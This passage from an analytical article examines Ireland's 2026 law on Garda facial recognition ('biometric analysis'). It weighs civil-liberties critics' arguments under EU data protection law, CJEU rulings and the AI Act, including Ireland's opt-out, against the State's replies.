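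Six months later, the general scheme covered any images the Garda could "legally access" and omitted the promised exclusion. According to Biometric Update's *Report released by justice committee on An Garda Síochána facial recognition bill*, the Data Protection Commission, Ireland's data regulator, was also concerned that gardaí could apply facial recognition to existing public databases without safeguards. There is no sign that ministers had decided to use the card, but a promise left out of the bill would not have bound future ministers.

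In June 2025, after an investigation lasting several years, the commission found that the Department of Social Protection had not identified a valid legal basis for processing cardholders' facial biometric data. It fined the department €550,000 and gave it nine months to find a legal basis or stop. It is unclear whether an appeal has changed that order. The decision vindicates much of what DRI and ICCL had said about the card, but it covered the department's own use of the data, not police use. Even if the department had to stop making templates, it could still have the photographs, and other software could make new templates from them.

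The 2026 Act does not allow gardaí to run an unknown face against the card's database, because that would be a search of named individuals. If another law let them obtain a suspect's card photograph during an investigation, the Act might allow them to look for him in their footage. That would be far less intrusive than searching 3.2 million faces. To keep the June 2023 promise, the second bill would have to exclude the card and passport databases explicitly.

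### Searches for foreign police

The late amendment on cooperation with police outside Ireland opened searches to any criminal offence. It also lets gardaí look for a victim of any offence, or for a threat to the security of "another state". The other force can be anywhere in the world, and the Act doesn't require the suspected conduct to be a crime in Ireland as well.

McGarr's larger objection in The Gist was that a police force elsewhere in the EU could avoid its own rules on facial recognition, including the need for outside approval, by sending its footage to Dublin. He called Ireland a "laundromat" for facial recognition evidence. Gardaí would run the search as "biometric analysis" and send back the results, so the foreign force would never have used the software itself.

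The amendment's wording gives him some support. It does not require gardaí to check whether the other force could lawfully have run the search in its own jurisdiction, and gardaí do not need a judge's permission to run the search for that force.

But even after the amendment, Gardaí may use only material obtained "in the course of the relevant investigation concerned by An Garda Síochána". If this means that the Garda must have an investigation of its own, a foreign force can't simply email a video to Dublin and ask for a search. If the "relevant investigation" can be the foreign one, a foreign force could use the route McGarr described. The Oireachtas text is unclear on this point, and a court might have to decide.

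Even on the broader reading, gardaí could find a person's other appearances in the footage but could not search a database to identify him. They would also have to add the search to a written list, and the foreign force would still have to follow its own law when it used the results. Many forces already have comparable software, so it is hard to know how many would ask gardaí to search for them, and McGarr gave no example of one that planned to. He has found a real gap in the drafting, but calling the service a "laundromat" assumes that the broader reading is correct and that foreign forces would use it. The Oireachtas could close most of the gap by requiring gardaí to refuse any search that the requesting force could not lawfully carry out itself.

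## The legal basis in Irish and EU law

ICCL and Digital Rights Ireland based their legal case against the 2023 scheme on three requirements. The law had to be clear enough for people to foresee when police might process their faces, each search had to be strictly necessary, and someone independent had to approve it in advance. The first two requirements come from the Law Enforcement Directive (LED), the EU's 2016 data protection rules for police. The third comes mostly from court rulings about phone records and airline passengers, so its force depends on how far those rulings apply to facial recognition.

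### Clear law and strict necessity

Recital 33 of the LED calls for national laws that are "clear and precise" and whose application people can foresee. ICCL and Digital Rights Ireland argued that the scheme failed this test because its list of offences was unfinished and it didn't define terms such as "progress an investigation". The 2026 Act is clearer about whom gardaí may look for and why. But it doesn't define "localising", so, as Costello and Cronin pointed out, it is unclear whether gardaí may follow a person only for a set period or for much longer. A Department of Justice spokesperson said the power would also cover voice and gait, according to Biometric Update's *Irish justice minister wants real-time FRT, gait biometrics in police investigative toolkit*.

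The two groups wanted the statute itself to settle most of the details, which the Law Enforcement Directive (LED) does not require. Under Recital 33, a legal basis need not be an act of parliament. A published code of practice approved by both houses could therefore supply much of the missing detail, but the groups' objection stands until there is one.

Article 10 of the LED allows police to process biometric data "only where strictly necessary" and with appropriate safeguards. The European Data Protection Board reads "strictly necessary" as "indispensable", and ICCL and Digital Rights Ireland concluded that a face search must be a last resort. Gardaí would hardly need software to identify a robber if the shopkeeper he robbed could name him, but they would have a much better case for using it to search 22,000 hours of riot footage.

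The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar conclusion in January 2023 in *V.S.* (C-205/21), a Bulgarian case about police taking fingerprints and photographs from everyone formally accused of an intentional crime. The court held that national law must oblige police to verify and demonstrate both that collecting the data is strictly necessary and that less intrusive measures would not be enough. Because *V.S.* concerns biometric data and the LED, it is closer to face searches than the three EU rulings the joint submission relied on.

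### What the EU court decided about phones and flights

The earliest of those three cases is *Digital Rights Ireland* (C-293/12), which DRI won in 2014. The court struck down a directive that made phone and internet companies store records of who contacted whom, when and from where, for between six months and two years. The judges accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim, but the directive covered practically everyone, including people with no link to serious crime, and did not require a court or independent body to approve police access beforehand.

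Graham Dwyer, whom a Dublin jury convicted of murder in 2015 after hearing evidence from phone records, brought the case that led to *G.D.* (C-140/20). In 2022 the EU Court of Justice held that states may not order general and indiscriminate storage of phone traffic and location data to fight serious crime. It also rejected Ireland's system for approving police access to the data, in which a police officer made the decision with help from a partly autonomous unit inside the force. The court held that whoever approves access must be independent of the investigation, and that a later review by a court cannot make up for a lack of independence.

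In *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), also from 2022, a Belgian rights group challenged the automated screening of airline passengers. The court upheld the EU's passenger data directive but interpreted it narrowly. Police could screen people on flights into and out of the EU for terrorism and for serious crime linked to air travel, provided a human checked each match. They would normally need independent approval to consult the stored records later.

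The rulings against mass storage apply only weakly to the 2026 Act, because it doesn't order shops to keep CCTV for the police and lets gardaí search only material from an investigation. They fit the 2023 scheme better, because it allowed much wider access to footage. The passenger ruling also gives the State some support, because the court accepted automated checks on huge numbers of people whom nobody suspected.

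The rulings on prior approval apply more readily to facial recognition. In *Landeck* (C-548/21), decided in October 2024, the Court of Justice of the EU applied the Law Enforcement Directive (LED) to Austrian police who had seized a man's phone over a parcel of cannabis and tried to unlock it. It held that, except in justified emergencies, police need advance approval from a court or independent body to access a phone's data where that access could seriously intrude on private life. Lawful possession of the phone did not by itself entitle police to access its data. Gardaí will similarly already have the footage when they use facial recognition.

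However, a phone can reveal most of a person's private life, unlike two clips from a street camera. A court could reasonably require approval before gardaí search a fortnight of footage from an entire district, but not before they compare two clips. This is an argument by analogy, because none of these EU cases involved a face search.

The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court, ruled on police use of facial recognition in *Glukhin v Russia* (2023). ICCL and Digital Rights Ireland cited the judgment for its description of the technology as "highly intrusive". Moscow police had apparently used facial recognition to trace a man who rode the metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. The court found that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression, and called for detailed rules and strong safeguards against abuse. The 2026 Act's limit to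 arrestable offences would probably rule out the Garda's own searches in a case like his.

### Who has to approve a search

If the reasoning in *G.D.* applies to facial recognition, the 2023 scheme's provision for approval by a chief superintendent was almost certainly unlawful, because such an officer is less independent than the unit the court had already found not independent enough. The justice committee recommended that a District Court judge decide instead.

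The government had accepted this kind of objection before. In November 2023 it deleted section 40 of the earlier Recording Devices Bill because of concerns that the power had no judicial authorisation or approval process, according to the Dáil debate on the *Garda Síochána (Recording Devices) Bill 2022* (Oireachtas, 2023). The 2023 Act also requires court authorisation for access to live CCTV feeds, as McGarr noted in *Humpty Dumpty's Wall of Biometric Bamboozlement* (The Gist).

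The text the Oireachtas enacted drops the requirement for a chief superintendent to approve biometric searches. Under Part 6A, the new part on biometric analysis, Garda personnel can run a search without anyone's approval if the purpose and the person sought fall within the Act. The code of practice could add an internal approval step, but it probably could not give a judge that role, since a judge's powers would have to come from legislation.

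The only judge involved reports to the Taoiseach each year, after the searches have taken place. Under section 49, those reports can cover effects on human rights. The judge can inspect the Garda's written list of searches.

ICCL and Digital Rights Ireland called the scheme's yearly review by a judge a weak safeguard. They argued that the judge would be busy and would have no staff, specialist training or technical adviser. They also complained that earlier reports on other surveillance powers had contained little detail, citing research by DRI's own chair, TJ McIntyre. A yearly review could reveal a pattern of poor searches, but only after they had taken place. Under *G.D.*, review after the fact does not replace independent approval where EU law requires it.

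### A search that the law presumes necessary

Section 43C(3) requires every analysis to be "necessary and proportionate", but omits the LED's word "strictly". Section 43C(4) presumes that an analysis meets this test if it follows Part 6A and any applicable code. If a garda follows these rules when searching footage from the permitted area and dates for a burglary suspect, the law presumes that the search was necessary, even if a neighbour had already offered to name the suspect.

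The scheme contained a similar presumption, and ICCL and Digital Rights Ireland warned that it could let gardaí run searches that were not strictly necessary. *V.S.* supports them because it requires the police to demonstrate strict necessity. Irish judges try to interpret national law consistently with EU law, so they might read "strictly" into the section and let a defendant rebut the presumption. But the defendant would have to know about the search, and Part 6A doesn't require gardaí to tell anyone. The prosecution's duty to disclose evidence should help people who stand trial, but it would do little for someone whom gardaí tracked and never charged.

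The presumption's effect therefore depends largely on the code. If the code makes gardaí record, for each search, why nothing less intrusive would work, then following it would largely mean passing the LED's test, and the presumption would do little harm. Biometric Update reported that the justice committee wanted necessity and proportionality assessments to be part of how the Garda operated the technology. If the code only limits area, time and storage, the conflict with *V.S.* would be hard to avoid.

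### One man in two clips

A shop camera films a man breaking a window at eight o'clock. Forty minutes later, a bus camera films a man who may be the same person. Software rates the two faces as very similar, but nobody knows his name.

Under the 2026 Act this is biometric analysis, which explicitly includes comparing biometric data from different pieces of investigation material. It would be biometric identification only if gardaí compared his face with a "database of one or more named individuals" to find out who he was.

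The EU's AI Act has no "named individuals" condition. Article 3(35) defines biometric identification as the automated recognition of human features to establish someone's identity by comparing their biometric data with the data of individuals "stored in a database". In The Gist, McGarr argued that matching one picture of a face with another is enough, so the Irish distinction is an invention. Costello and Cronin also objected that the condition does not appear in EU law. They found support for a broader definition in the European Commission's draft guidelines and in those of the European Data Protection Board, to which Ireland's Data Protection Commission belongs. The positions of the Data Protection Commission, the Law Society and the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission on the final Irish wording are unclear.

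McGarr says little about two parts of the EU definition, which requires that the comparison aim to establish someone's identity and that it be made against a database. The State can argue that linking two clips shows only that the same stranger appears in both. Two clips may also not amount to a database. These replies get weaker as the collection grows. Thousands of stored, searchable templates from a riot inquiry look very much like a database, and gardaí would usually search them to find out who somebody is.

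The government's explanations of biometric analysis don't fit together well. When the bill was published, Irish Legal News' *Garda biometric analysis bill published* explained that the analysis "does not seek to identify a person" and only finds their appearances in footage. But McGarr quotes Jim O'Callaghan, the justice minister, telling the Seanad that the analysis is "trying to identify unidentified individuals" and checking whether the same person appears on another screen.

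O'Callaghan gave a better defence in the same debate, after Alice-Mary Higgins, an independent senator, called the new term a way to "sidestep" EU safeguards. According to Biometric Update's *Irish regulators clash over legal terms in bill on police use*, he replied that identification means checking biometric information against a biometric database, while analysis filters and sorts material to speed up an investigation. He added that the AI Act has direct effect whatever the Irish parliament does.

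McGarr also emphasised the minister's remark that the bill drew its distinction "irrespective of what the AI Act says". O'Callaghan may only have meant that an Irish court would use the Irish definition to decide what Part 6A permits, which is correct. But an Irish definition can't change what counts as identification under the AI Act, and any EU duty that binds the Garda applies to the software however the search is defined in Irish law.

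The Irish definition is also unclear about searches that use a single photograph. Part 6A lets gardaí search footage for "a particular, identified, individual". If they load one photograph of a named suspect and the software matches it to an unknown man in the footage, they have learned his name by comparing his face with that of a named person. Whether this is a permitted analysis or a forbidden identification seems to depend on whether a single photograph can be a "database", and the words "one or more" suggest that it can.

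### Ireland's opt-out from the AI Act

McGarr's main evidence that the 2026 Act breaks EU law is Article 26(10) of the AI Act, which covers identification from recorded footage. The article is less strict than the general need for prior judicial oversight that he described. An administrative authority can give the authorisation if its decision is binding and open to judicial review, and police may ask for it up to 48 hours late. McGarr's quotation also leaves out an exemption for the initial identification of a potential suspect based on objective facts directly linked to the offence, so a first attempt to identify the man at the window might need no authorisation.

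Ireland's opt-out is a bigger problem for McGarr's argument. Protocol 21 to the EU treaties gives Ireland a special position on justice and policing. Recital 40 of the AI Act applies it by listing rules that do not bind Ireland when its police process personal data. The list includes Article 26(10) and most of the restrictions on live facial recognition. McGarr does not mention the opt-out in this newsletter or in the later one in which The Gist repeated the argument.

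The opt-out applies only where Ireland is not bound by EU rules on police cooperation that require compliance with the data protection provisions in question. An ordinary Irish burglary inquiry would not normally involve such rules, so Article 26(10) probably does not apply to it. The article may apply if gardaí search footage for another EU force under a cooperation law that Ireland has joined. The late amendment on foreign police could therefore be where McGarr's argument is strongest.

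Costello and Cronin's version of the argument holds up better under the opt-out because it doesn't depend on Article 26(10) alone. They pointed out that the AI Act treats both biometric identification and biometric categorisation by police as "high risk", and that the bill lacked the safeguards this requires. Recital 40 does not exempt Ireland from the high-risk rules as a whole. Article 14(5), for example, requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, unless EU or national law treats this as disproportionate for policing. The 2026 Act requires only one reviewer and gives no reason why two would be disproportionate. Whether a search counts as identification therefore still matters, even if no judge has to approve the search.

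These duties may not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for biometric systems. The European Parliament supported a delay, according to Biometric Update's *EU Parliament backs delaying AI Act deadlines for biometrics, high-risk applications*. It is unclear which date now applies.

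Costello and Cronin thought a separate Irish bill, the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026, could supply some of the missing safeguards, but that it would have to rewrite the definitions to remove the ambiguity. The junior minister Niamh Smyth told the Dáil that this bill would "give full effect in Ireland" to the AI Act, according to The Anglo-Celt's *Government introduces AI Bill*.

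The LED has a similar opt-out in its recital 99, which may be the State's least discussed defence. Ireland still wrote the directive's rules into its Data Protection Act 2018, and these apply to gardaí in domestic cases. Whether the directive itself binds Ireland could matter in court, because a newer Irish statute can override an older one but not EU law that binds the State. If a judge decided that the LED did not bind Ireland in purely domestic investigations, DRI would have to rely more on the Irish Constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights.

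### Could convictions fall?

ICCL and Digital Rights Ireland warned in 2024 that an unlawful scheme would expose the State to "Dwyer-type" cases, in which defendants challenge the evidence and otherwise strong prosecutions suffer. McGarr repeated the warning in 2026. In such a case, gardaí would use a face search to build a prosecution, a court would later find that the search broke EU law, and the convicted person would ask an appeal court to exclude any evidence that came from it.

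An unlawful search does not automatically overturn a conviction, as Dwyer's case shows. He won at the EU court in Luxembourg, but it left Irish judges to decide whether the phone evidence was admissible. The Court of Appeal upheld his conviction in March 2023, and the Supreme Court did the same in July 2024.

A future defendant might do better because campaigners have spent years pointing out the problems with this law. Irish courts are more forgiving when investigators relied in good faith on a law that nobody had yet found flawed. However, gardaí would be following an Act of the Oireachtas, and a face search will often produce only a lead, with other evidence proving the case in court. The more likely result for the State is years of litigation, with some convictions at risk where the match was central.

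It is unclear whether anyone has challenged the 2026 Act in court. President Catherine Connolly signed the bill after considering it, according to the President of Ireland's *Connolly signs the Garda Síochána (Recording Devices) (Amendment) Bill 2025* (2026). The Act can still be challenged under the Constitution because she did not first refer the bill to the Supreme Court, which would have ruled out a later challenge if it had upheld the bill. DRI may be able to sue without waiting for a defendant to contest the Act, because in 2010 the High Court allowed it to bring its data retention case on the public's behalf. That case took eight years from the first filing to the ruling by the EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg.
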